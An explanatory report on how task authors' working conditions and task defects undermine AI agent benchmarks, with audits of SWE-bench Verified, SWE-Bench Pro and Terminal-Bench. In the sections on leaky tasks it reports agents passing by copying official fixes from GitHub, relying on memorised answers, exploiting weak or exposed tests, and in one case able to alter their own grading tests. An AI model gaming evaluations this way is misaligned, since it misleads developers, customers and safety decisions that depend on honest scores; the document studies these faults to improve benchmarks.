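# How the working conditions of task authors affect the validity of AI agent benchmarks

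## Agent benchmark tasks and the people who write them

An AI agent benchmark is a set of tasks in which an AI system takes many steps in a computer environment and receives a grade on the result. The system might have to repair a program or value a company from a folder of spreadsheets. AI companies report the scores when they release a model, and customers consult those scores when choosing a model for real work.

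The people who write agent benchmark tasks, or adapt them from existing material, include employees of the company behind the benchmark, academics who will be credited on a paper, hobbyists competing for a prize, and contractors whom a recruiting firm pays by the hour or by the task. A badly made task can fail an agent that did the work correctly or pass one that did not. Plausible causes include payment only on delivery, short deadlines and the departure of a project's earlier staff. No published study appears to link task authors' pay, hours or length of service to the defect rate of an agent benchmark, so any answer has to draw on audits of finished benchmarks, research into piecework in other fields and studies of software teams.

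### The parts of a task

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI model joined to a harness, the software that gives the model information and carries out the actions it proposes. The task author supplies everything the agent works on. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) divides a coding task into four parts: an instruction, an environment, a reference solution and a grader.

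Suppose an open-source program exports invoices to a file and writes the dates month first. The instruction for a small task might be to put the year first and change nothing else in the export. The environment is a container, an isolated system that holds one fixed version of the program's code and the tools to run it. The reference solution is the task author's own fix, perhaps five changed lines, which the agent never sees. The grader runs hidden tests that export a few sample invoices and compare the dates with the expected ones, then runs the program's older tests to check that the agent's change broke nothing.

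In a run, the agent reads the instruction, looks through the code, edits it and tries it out until the agent stops or reaches a limit on steps or time, and then the grader runs. Real tasks are much bigger than the invoice example. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the median instruction has 148 words and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Office work seldom comes with tests, so task authors often write a rubric for it, a list of statements that a second AI model marks true or false of the agent's output.

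The grader is probably the hardest part to write, because its author has to allow for correct solutions unlike their own. For example, if the author fixed a date format in one function and the tests call that function directly, an agent that made an equally good repair elsewhere will fail. The reference solution shows only that someone who already knows the answer can do the task, and that person may know things the instruction leaves out. An independent solve, in which someone other than the author attempts the task with only what the agent would have, is a stricter check.

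### When a score is valid

Here, a benchmark score is valid evidence of an ability only if agents pass tasks because they have that ability and fail because they lack it. A task defect is any fault in a task that makes agents pass or fail for another reason.

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can make small repairs to unfamiliar code. One agent fixes the invoice dates but fails because the grader compares the whole exported file character by character and rejects it over a trailing space. Another agent passes by copying the official fix from the project's later history, which was left in the container, so its result doesn't show whether it could have written the fix itself. Both results count toward the same percentage, and a reader of the leaderboard cannot distinguish them from valid results.

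Vrdoljak and colleagues required that the tasks in a coding benchmark resemble real engineering, that the grading accept every correct solution and reject incorrect ones, and that the solutions not already be in the models' training data. They also told task authors not to make a task difficult by relying on a fact that appears nowhere in the code, because an agent would have to guess it.

Validity also depends on how broad a claim the task is used to support. If perfectly built, the invoice task is fair evidence about a model's ability to make small repairs but very poor evidence about whether it could replace an engineer. The main concern here is the narrower fault of a task that fails to measure even what its author intended.

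### Where tasks come from

The cheapest way to get many tasks is to mine them from existing software projects. SWE-bench, which made this method standard for coding benchmarks, contains 2,294 tasks from twelve Python projects. SWE-Bench Pro is a more recent example with longer problems. Each task starts from a merged code change, meaning one that the project's maintainers have accepted. The report of the problem becomes the instruction, the accepted change becomes the reference solution, and the tests that came with it become the grader. Vrdoljak and colleagues point to two weaknesses. The fix is public, so a model may have seen it in training. The original developers also wrote their tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests are unreliable for grading a different one.

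A mined task's code and tests were not written for the benchmark, so the benchmark's pay rates cannot explain faults in them. Work for the benchmark begins later, when people screen candidate tasks or rewrite unclear instructions. Mined tasks are therefore a useful comparison, because any defects they share with tasks written to order need an explanation other than how the task authors were treated.

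An authored task is one that somebody wrote for the benchmark. A company can have its own staff write the tasks. Researchers at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, did this for τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers, and the company has since extended it. Academic projects often have no budget for authors and offer credit instead. The organizers of Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, offered co-authorship of the paper to people whose tasks they accepted. Organizers can also post a bounty or prize, as the nonprofit evaluator METR did for its suite of autonomy tasks.

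The remaining way to find task authors is through firms that recruit professionals as contractors. Toptal, a freelance network, supplied the engineers for ExpertCrowd-SWE. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 engineering tasks built by experts from Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce data for AI companies. Mercor also supplied the experts for its own APEX series.

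How task authors are hired does not determine how they are paid or how tight their deadlines are. A contractor may earn an hourly wage or a fee per accepted task, and an employee may face a tighter deadline than a freelancer.

### Mercor's APEX

APEX, the AI Productivity Index, is the best-documented case of a contractor marketplace, Mercor, building benchmarks under its own name. The first version appeared in September 2025 with 200 cases from law, medicine, investment banking and management consulting. Mercor said the cases cost more than $500,000 to develop, or over $2,500 each, but this total does not show how much the authors received. The original APEX is not strictly an agent benchmark, because the model only reads a prompt and some documents and writes an answer, but it does show how Mercor picks its authors.

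*The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how contributors were selected and their prompts reviewed for an extended version of the benchmark with 400 cases. Candidates had a 30- to 45-minute interview, and those who did well spent one to two hours writing prompts and rubrics in a paid assessment. Contributors submitted each prompt to a reviewer, who could approve it, ask for changes or reject it. They wrote the rubric only after the prompt was approved. Mercor dropped experts who underperformed. The number of experts grew from 76 to 137 during the expansion.

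The agent version followed in January 2026. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 256 experts from Mercor's marketplace contributed to it, with an average of 12.9 years' experience. Teams first spent five to ten days acting out a project, with members playing the partner, an analyst and the client. They sent emails, did research and produced slide decks and spreadsheets. The material from each project became a "world" of 166 files on average, and experts then wrote tasks that an agent could do only with the files and applications inside that world. The benchmark has 33 worlds and 480 tasks, split evenly among banking, consulting and corporate law.

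Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, about four on average, and an agent passes only if it meets every one, so one mistaken criterion is enough to fail a correct answer. Vidgen and colleagues compared the AI model that applies the rubrics with human graders on 747 judgments and found 98.5% agreement. This is good evidence that the model applies the criteria as written. The independent solves are more direct evidence of whether the experts wrote the right criteria.

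Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks worked through 96 of them, a fifth of the benchmark, from scratch. They found a minor problem with the prompt, the rubric or the accompanying data in 10% of them. The team fixed these problems and applied the same fixes to the rest of the dataset. If the sample was typical, nearly 40 of the other 384 tasks had a comparable problem before the fixes. Applying the same fixes elsewhere will correct mistakes that many authors repeated, such as a vague rounding instruction, but not a mistake that one author made in a single task.

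The task writers were experienced professionals, working with several rounds of review on a benchmark that carries the company's name. The 10% is therefore a rough guide to what remains when conditions are fairly good. The figure for a cheaper or faster project is hard to estimate because there is no second version of APEX-Agents to compare.

### The contractor market in late 2026

Mercor's growth gives some idea of this market's size. Foody (2026), who runs the company, announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier. Mercor counts more than five million experts in its network, but far fewer are working at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day.

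That works out at about $133 per person per day. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed an average rate of $86 an hour, at which $133 is roughly an hour and a half of paid work. The two figures come from different months and both originate with the company, so this estimate is only indicative. But it fits Angelo's description of the work, in which contractors have no set hours and some log ten a week while others log forty or more.

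Mercor has many competitors. AITraining.jobs, a website that gathers listings from the platforms' own job boards, showed 4,968 open roles from 60 platforms on December 5, 2026. The advertised rates below come mostly from that site. Contractors' earnings may differ, since they also depend on how much work a platform offers and how many hours it will pay for on one task.

| Work advertised | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
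|---|---|---|
| All roles | Typically $35–$150, median $50 | AITraining.jobs |
| Software and IT | $30–$110, lowest to highest platform median | AITraining.jobs |
| Law | $20–$141, lowest to highest platform median | AITraining.jobs |
| Medicine and nursing | $37–$180, lowest to highest platform median | AITraining.jobs |
| Finance and accounting | $18–$180, lowest to highest platform median | AITraining.jobs |
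| Software engineers, top rate | $120 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys, top rate | $400 | PYMNTS |

The overall median is from AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), the ranges by field are from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, and the top rates are from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Rates vary partly because platforms hire in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times what the worst-paying one does for the same kind of work. Because contractors' pay differs so much, a claim about how they affect benchmark quality needs to specify which contractors it covers.

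Most of these listings are for making training data, the examples and graded exercises from which models learn. The same people also write benchmarks, at least at Mercor. Bencheck and colleagues prioritized experts with data-labeling experience when recruiting for APEX, and Foody says AI labs and corporate customers use the same expert network and evaluation methods. Occasionally, a listing is specifically for benchmark work. In *Geophysics Expert*, a December 2026 advertisement on AITraining.jobs, Mercor offers $80 to $90 an hour to design and review benchmarks on mineral exploration data.

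### What the evidence covers

This overlap matters because journalists have written far more about training data than about benchmarks. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) is typical in that it covers people who train models. It describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier and similar platforms as labor middlemen in an industry where even highly qualified workers are expendable. Some of this presumably applies to benchmark authors who come through the same platforms, but it is unclear how much, since a company may well spend more on checking a benchmark that it publishes under its own name than on training exercises that nobody outside will see.

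Few benchmark papers disclose what task authors earned or how many hours they worked. When papers do give times, these are usually for solving a task. Vidgen and colleagues, for instance, report that tasks took an average of 1.37 hours in their independent solves, compared with the experts' estimate of 1.70 hours. Writing a task, with its rubric and worked answer, could take far longer.

Piece rates, time pressure and turnover come up repeatedly in the research that does exist. A piece rate is pay per task delivered or accepted rather than per hour, and bounties and prizes are variants of it. Time pressure means having less time than careful work on the task requires, because of a deadline, a quota or a fee too small to justify more hours. Turnover is the rate at which authors and reviewers leave a project and are replaced. Some turnover comes with the contractor model. Angelo reported that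 individual Mercor projects last weeks or months, so the person who wrote a task may have left by the time somebody finds a fault in it.

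## Broken, unsolvable and leaky tasks, and how each distorts a score

A broken task is one whose instruction, environment or grader can cause correct work to fail. Many broken tasks reject only some correct solutions, typically those that differ from the author's own. An unsolvable task is a broken task on which no permitted attempt can earn credit. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction that tells the agent to inspect a project's history with Git, a version-tracking tool, when the container has neither Git nor the history.

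A leaky task lets an agent earn credit without the ability the task is supposed to measure. The agent may be able to read the answer in the environment, the model may have seen it in public material during training, or the grader may check too little.

### Telling a defect from a hard task

A very hard task can still be sound, as long as someone with the ability could pass it using only the instruction, files and time that the agent gets. If every model fails a task, the pass rate doesn't show whether the task is unsolvable or just beyond current models.

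A solve by someone other than the author is better evidence. It shows that the task can be solved, though the task may still be broken, since the solver may have happened to choose the one approach the grader accepts. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because the solver may have lacked the skill.

Vague instructions are a borderline case. Engineers often receive vague requests and work out the details from the surrounding code, so an author may reasonably want to test whether an agent can do the same. Wang and colleagues separate major issues, which make a task unsolvable, from minor ones, which someone with enough expertise can resolve.

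Time and memory limits are another borderline case. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 was repaired to produce version 2.1. The repair required the reference solution and the grader to run reliably within each task's limits, and any limit that was too tight was raised to at least 1.5 times what they needed. A task that doesn't meet this requirement is broken, because even its author's solution may fail. If a task does meet it, a tight limit mainly penalizes slow agents. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits to as much as 32 times the original, most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.4, disappeared, because the slower harness had mostly been running out of time.

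### Examples from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 mined tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024, after three engineers reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two broken tasks that passed this review.

The task pylint-4551 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of a Python program's structure. A user reported that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the instruction, but the hidden test file imports the function before it tests anything. If an agent fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name, the import fails and the agent gets no credit.

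The task sympy-18199 is from the mathematics library SymPy. It concerns a function that solves xⁿ = a modulo p, where only the remainder after division by p counts. The function missed the solution x = 0 when a was a multiple of p. The developers fixed this together with two other reported problems, and their tests cover all three. The instruction describes only the missing zero, so an agent that fixes only that will fail the tests.

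Both faults come from the tests' origin as checks on one particular code change.

Strictly speaking, neither task is unsolvable, because an agent could happen to choose the name `get_annotation`, or notice and repair SymPy's other two problems. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor rated both tasks as major, without OpenAI's account of them as input. That rating is a little too severe if "unsolvable" means that no permitted attempt can succeed.

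An agent can also pass a broken task from memory. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the instruction does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that the software project, Django, might have added this parameter around version 4.1, which it did. A task that is nearly unsolvable without knowledge of the project's release notes can therefore be leaky for a model that remembers them.

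A later score suggests that this happens often. OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. If all 82 were unsolvable, no agent could score above 83.6%, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* cites a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that model solved every other task, it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82. The score doesn't show how much the model relied on memory and how much on good guesses about what the original developers did.

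SWE-bench Verified has leaky tasks too. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) identified 26 tasks, about 5% of the benchmark, whose tests were too weak. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the charting library seaborn, which had trouble fitting a curve to data with missing values. In the test data, any point missing one coordinate is also missing the other. An agent from IBM removed missing values from each coordinate separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. Its fix passes the test but stops with an error when a point lacks just one coordinate.

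### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues also introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks. It is based on two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task.

This distinction is about where a fault lies, whereas "broken" and "leaky" describe which way the fault pushes the result. Either kind of validity can fail in either direction:

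| | Correct work can fail (broken) | Credit without the ability (leaky) |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity fails | The container lacks a program that the instruction tells the agent to use | The agent can alter the tests that will grade it |
| Outcome validity fails | The tests require a function name that the instruction never gives | The tests miss a case that an incorrect fix gets wrong |

Checks on task validity include whether the environment resets fully between runs, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether a reference solution works. Checks on outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. For example, a grader that searches a reply for the right answer should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. A third group covers how openly the developers report known flaws.

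Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts give little indication of how wrong the scores were, so the researchers also measured the size of several errors.

On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, some requests are deliberately impossible to grant, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the airline's rules and refuse. The grader then checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find this kind of fault, but nine of the ten benchmarks reported no result for any trivial agent.

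SWE-Lancer consists of software jobs from a freelance marketplace. Its designers did not fully isolate the tests from the agent, and Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. This result does not show how much published SWE-Lancer scores were inflated, because that depends on whether the agents behind those scores exploited the weakness.

The error was much smaller on WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on copies of websites. Zhu and colleagues estimated that its graders overstated performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. One task was to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, or 53 in total, and the AI model judging the answer accepted it.

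KernelBench tests whether an AI system can write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its grader runs each kernel on random numbers but never varies the data's shape or memory layout, so a kernel that works for only one shape and layout can pass. Zhu and colleagues had an AI model propose extra tests, checked those tests by hand and ran them on kernels generated by the company Sakana AI. They concluded that the original grader overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. Kang (2025), one of the checklist's creators, instead gives the figure as 31% of the kernels that had passed, in the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*. Either error is large enough to change conclusions about how well AI can write kernels.

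These four errors all inflate scores. Defects can also depress them, as on OSWorld, where changes to live websites caused correct work to fail.

### The arithmetic of a defective benchmark

A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a share u of the tasks are unsolvable, so every agent fails them, and that a share l are leaky, so every agent passes them. The remaining tasks, a share of 1 − u − l, are sound, and an agent passes a fraction p of these. Its observed score is then

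observed score = (1 − u − l)p + l

If 20% of the tasks are unsolvable and 5% are leaky, u is 0.20, l is 0.05 and the formula becomes 0.75p + 0.05:

| True success rate on sound tasks | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 42.5% |
| 90% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 80% |

Because of the leaky tasks, no agent scores below 5%, and because of the unsolvable ones, none scores above 80%. This shrinks the differences between agents by a quarter, so two agents with true success rates of 50% and 90% score 30 points apart instead of 40. Scores are too high for agents whose true rate is below 20% and too low for those above it.

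Progress is especially hard to see once models solve nearly all the sound tasks. Suppose a new model scores 95% on sound tasks and the previous one scored 90%, so the failure rate has halved. The observed score rises from 72.5% to 76.25%, and failures appear to fall by only about one-seventh. Someone who sees only the leaderboard might conclude that progress has stalled.

If u and l are known, subtracting l from the observed score and dividing the result by 1 − u − l gives the true rate. In practice they rarely are, so an observed 72.5% could come from an agent with a true rate of 90% on this defective benchmark or from an agent with a true rate of 72.5% on a flawless one.

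The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a rough test of the model. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. If all 28 had been unsolvable and the other 61 sound, an agent that scored 60% before the repair should have scored about 87% afterward. The line that the researchers fitted to the scores of 19 agents on both versions predicts only about 64% for such an agent.

The difference arose partly because agents could already pass some of the 28 tasks part of the time. Most of the 28 were also hard, so agents often still failed them after the repair, and some repairs made a task stricter. Just five tasks, on which pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, accounted for about 63% of the total change across the repaired tasks. The share of tasks with a defect is therefore a poor guide to how many points agents lose to the defects.

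Removing suspect tasks is a weaker test of whether they were broken than repairing them. Wang and colleagues report that average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after they removed the tasks their auditor had flagged. But removing tasks that agents usually fail raises the average even if those tasks were only hard. A repaired task stays in the benchmark, so agents still have to solve it.

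### When defects affect agents unequally

In the simple model, defects never change the order of the agents, because a higher p always means a higher observed score. This depends on every agent failing all the unsolvable tasks and passing all the leaky ones, but real agents do neither. For example, the GPT-4o agent on τ-bench scored less than an agent that did nothing, so it must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing.

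A more realistic formula lets each agent have its own success rate on each kind of task. Let b be the share of broken tasks, r the fraction of them that a particular agent passes anyway, and q the fraction of leaky tasks it passes:

observed score = (1 − b − l)p + br + lq

Suppose again that 20% of the tasks are broken and 5% are leaky, which leaves 75% sound. Agent A solves 80% of the sound tasks and none of the broken ones. Because it always does the work properly, it also passes only 80% of the leaky ones. Its score is 60 + 0 + 4 = 64%. Agent B solves 76% of the sound tasks, but it has memorized enough from training to pass a quarter of the broken ones and all of the leaky ones. Its score is 57 + 5 + 5 = 67%, so it ranks above Agent A even though it is worse at the work.

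With these shares of defective tasks, the worse agent could overcome a deficit of up to 33 points on the sound tasks. To overcome a deficit that large, it would have to pass every defective task while its rival passed none, which is very unlikely. Reversals between agents of similar ability are much more plausible.

The changes on Terminal-Bench were similarly modest. The rankings before and after the repair had a correlation of 0.958, but individual scores changed by up to 12 points and some agents moved by as many as three places. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the company's own harness, gained over 7 points more than the fitted line predicts and climbed three places. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. They rarely solved hard tasks, so making more of those tasks solvable helped them little.

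On SWE-bench Verified, Zhu and colleagues report that weak tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. Many of the agents had nearly identical scores to begin with, so even small corrections could change their order. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examines the top 30 agents as of September 2026, using results from stricter tests that rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passing solutions. This correction reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of adjacent agents whose scores had differed. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs.

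The order of closely ranked agents on that leaderboard was therefore mostly noise even before the correction. The original tests could not statistically separate the top 23 agents from one another, but the stricter tests separated a leading group of five from the rest.

Wrong reference answers create a similar uncertainty. In BIRD, a benchmark for writing database queries, reviewers had found errors in 11.65% of a sample of 500 reference queries. Zhu and colleagues assumed that each error was equally likely to turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass, and calculated that the top-ranked agent's true rank could be anywhere from first to thirteenth.

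A fault outside any single task can also distort rankings. τ-bench's grader determines the correct final state of the database by resetting it and running the reference solution, and it does not restore the agent's version afterward. This does not affect the benchmark's own software, because that software uses the result the grader returns. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a separate harness that scored each run after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution's work. The harness therefore graded that work instead of the agent's.

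Chen corrected the fault by replaying 4,320 runs on a clean database, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's score dropped by between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. The fault had raised weaker agents' scores most, since they had more failures that could be wrongly recorded as successes.

### Small defect rates and safety thresholds

Benchmark scores also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to release. Such decisions often depend on whether a score is above a threshold, so a defect rate that barely affects a ranking can put a model on the wrong side of it.

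METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability. METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which it crosses that probability. It publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success. A 99% horizon would be more useful for work where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, since an AI may need to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using.

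In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR explained that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with label noise (wrong results caused by broken or unfair tasks) far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks at every length were unsolvable, even a perfect agent would score 98% at every length. No model's curve could reach 99%, so METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

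The same 2% of unsolvable tasks would matter far less for a less reliable agent. An agent that solves half of the sound tasks would score 49% instead of 50%, but one that fails 1% of them would appear to fail about 3%. Leaky tasks make little difference to the scores of highly reliable agents. If 2% of the tasks were leaky and none were unsolvable, an agent that solves 97% of sound tasks would score 97.1%.

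For tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring result, so unsolvable tasks create a false sense of safety. Suppose a developer has promised to add safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If 3% of the tasks are unsolvable, a model that completes 51% of the sound ones will score 49.5%, and the developer will not add the safeguards. Leaky tasks cause the opposite mistake. If 5% of the tasks are leaky, a model that completes 48% of the sound ones could score 50.6%, and the developer would add safeguards that its rule did not require.

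## What error audits have found, and what they say about causes

Published audits have found a far higher share of defective tasks in well-known benchmarks than the 2% to 5% in these examples. OpenAI examined two coding benchmarks closely in 2026, and Wang and colleagues ran an AI auditor over 168 benchmarks of many kinds. Smaller audits by critics, competitors and the benchmarks' own makers give some idea of how far to trust those results.

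### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had engineers examine the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any fault they reported.

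The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In roughly 49 of these, the tests required code details that the instruction did not specify, like the function name in the pylint task. In about 26 others, the tests checked behavior that the instruction did not require, as in the SymPy task.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, and broken tasks are bound to be common among those. The 82 broken tasks are about 16% of all 500. This is a minimum, because the engineers did not look at the other 362. Few of those can be unsolvable, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may be leaky. Models tend to pass leaky tasks, so an audit that starts from failures will usually miss them.

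OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks from the data company Scale AI. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reviewed 100 randomly chosen tasks and argued that many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task is to let users register without an email address, but the tests always supply one. The tests for another task date from a time when the program wrongly treated "is not one of" as "is one of", so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

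In July, OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter first checked each task's instruction, tests and previous attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspect. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests, explored the code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task.

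The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Where the agents identified a kind of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%, a difference of about 39 tasks.

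OpenAI concluded that the agents' labels were conservative. The engineers may have been too strict. They could also consult the filter's analysis before choosing a label, so their judgments were not fully independent of it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any broken tasks among them.

### How models scored 80% when 30% of the tasks were broken

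OpenAI also reported that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all 200 tasks that the agents judged broken had been unsolvable, no model could have scored more than 72.6%. For the engineers' 249, the limit would have been 65.9%. The model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, which must include at least 56 of the agents' 200 and at least 105 of the engineers' 249.

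This is partly because OpenAI uses "broken" more broadly than this reference does. It includes leaky tasks, whose tests check too little and so are easier to pass than they should be. The agents found about 30 of these and the engineers about 69. If the model passed all of them, they would make up more than half of the minimum in either case.

Most of the other tasks are probably solvable, since an overly strict test rejects only some correct solutions. SWE-Bench Pro's instructions also include a list of requirements, which people wrote to tell the agent what the tests expect. The LessWrong critic found that these lists often also described how the official fix worked. A model with that much guidance may well choose the name or output format that a strict test requires.

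Some agents copied the official fix. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, an account of Scale AI's repair of the benchmark, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that a frontier model had copied the fix word for word from GitHub, the website that hosts the original projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to GitHub, only 237 of those results held up. The other 114 amount to almost 16% of the benchmark. A copied fix passes even an unfair test, because the project's developers wrote the test for that fix. It is unclear whether the model that scored 80.3% had copied anything, but copying on this scale could explain much of the puzzle.

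Memorization probably mattered less on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found some signs that models had been trained on SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but no model could reproduce a complete official fix.

Also, some of the tasks may never have been broken. In the last round of Scale AI's repairs, AI auditors flagged 200 tasks, and the company left 43 of them unchanged after engineers reviewed the flags. If OpenAI's reviewers made similar mistakes, the true share of broken tasks is somewhat below 30%.

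Dan and colleagues discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the remaining 642 with the internet blocked, so nearly all of them are now solvable.

### Auto Benchmark Audit

In Wang and colleagues' system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one AI agent collects a task's files and another checks them for faults in the instruction, the environment and the grading. The rule for severity is a thought experiment in which five experienced developers see only the instruction. An issue is major if the instruction omits or obscures something that expertise could not supply. A task that is clear but very difficult has no issue.

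The main results, from May 2026, are based on the files alone, without any recorded attempts. The auditor found major issues in 8,819 of 34,285 tasks, or 25.7%, and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
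| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Multimodal | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agentic and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Math | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Most of these are not agent benchmarks, and many consist of single-answer questions with no environment. The averages also depend heavily on which benchmarks are in each group and how many tasks the auditor took from them. MedChain alone supplied about a quarter of the medical tasks with major issues. Among the agentic benchmarks, the rate ranged from none of 114 tasks in the telecom part of τ²-bench to 93 of 200 in AgentIF. The auditor also makes mistakes, and human reviewers fully agreed with only 73% of a sample of its major findings.

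To estimate the effect on scores, Wang and colleagues also gave the auditor recordings of agents' attempts and recalculated the leaderboards without the flagged tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, removing all the flagged tasks raised the leading agent's score from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three agents kept their places, but one lower-ranked agent rose eight places and another fell eight. Removing only the tasks with major issues raised the leading agent's score to 84.1%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, one agent fell seven places. The average gain was largest on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, at about 12.8 percentage points.

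An auditor that can see recordings of failed attempts might flag tasks just because agents failed them. Wang and colleagues tested this by looking at the tasks that agents had passed. On most benchmarks, the auditor flagged at least as many of these tasks with the recordings as without them, so it was not just flagging failures. Some of the gain in scores may still come from removing tasks that were merely hard.

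### Why the defect rates cannot be ranked

Different auditors have reached very different rates even for the same benchmark, so these figures don't show that SWE-Bench Pro, at about 30%, is worse than SWE-bench Verified, at 16%. For the same reason, the 25.7% average over 168 benchmarks doesn't show that both are typical.

Datacurve, a data vendor, audited SWE-Bench Pro and reported that the benchmark's graders produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* (2026), Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, had ten model setups attempt each one three times, and asked an AI judge whether each attempt solved the problem. The percentages therefore measure how often the graders gave a wrong result, not the share of tasks with a fault.

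| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks with a major issue, judged from the files | 85 of 731 (11.6%) |
| OpenAI, agent-assisted | Tasks judged broken | 200 of 731 (27.4%) |
| OpenAI, engineers | Tasks judged broken | 249 of 731 (34.1%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks discarded | 89 of 731 (12.2%) |
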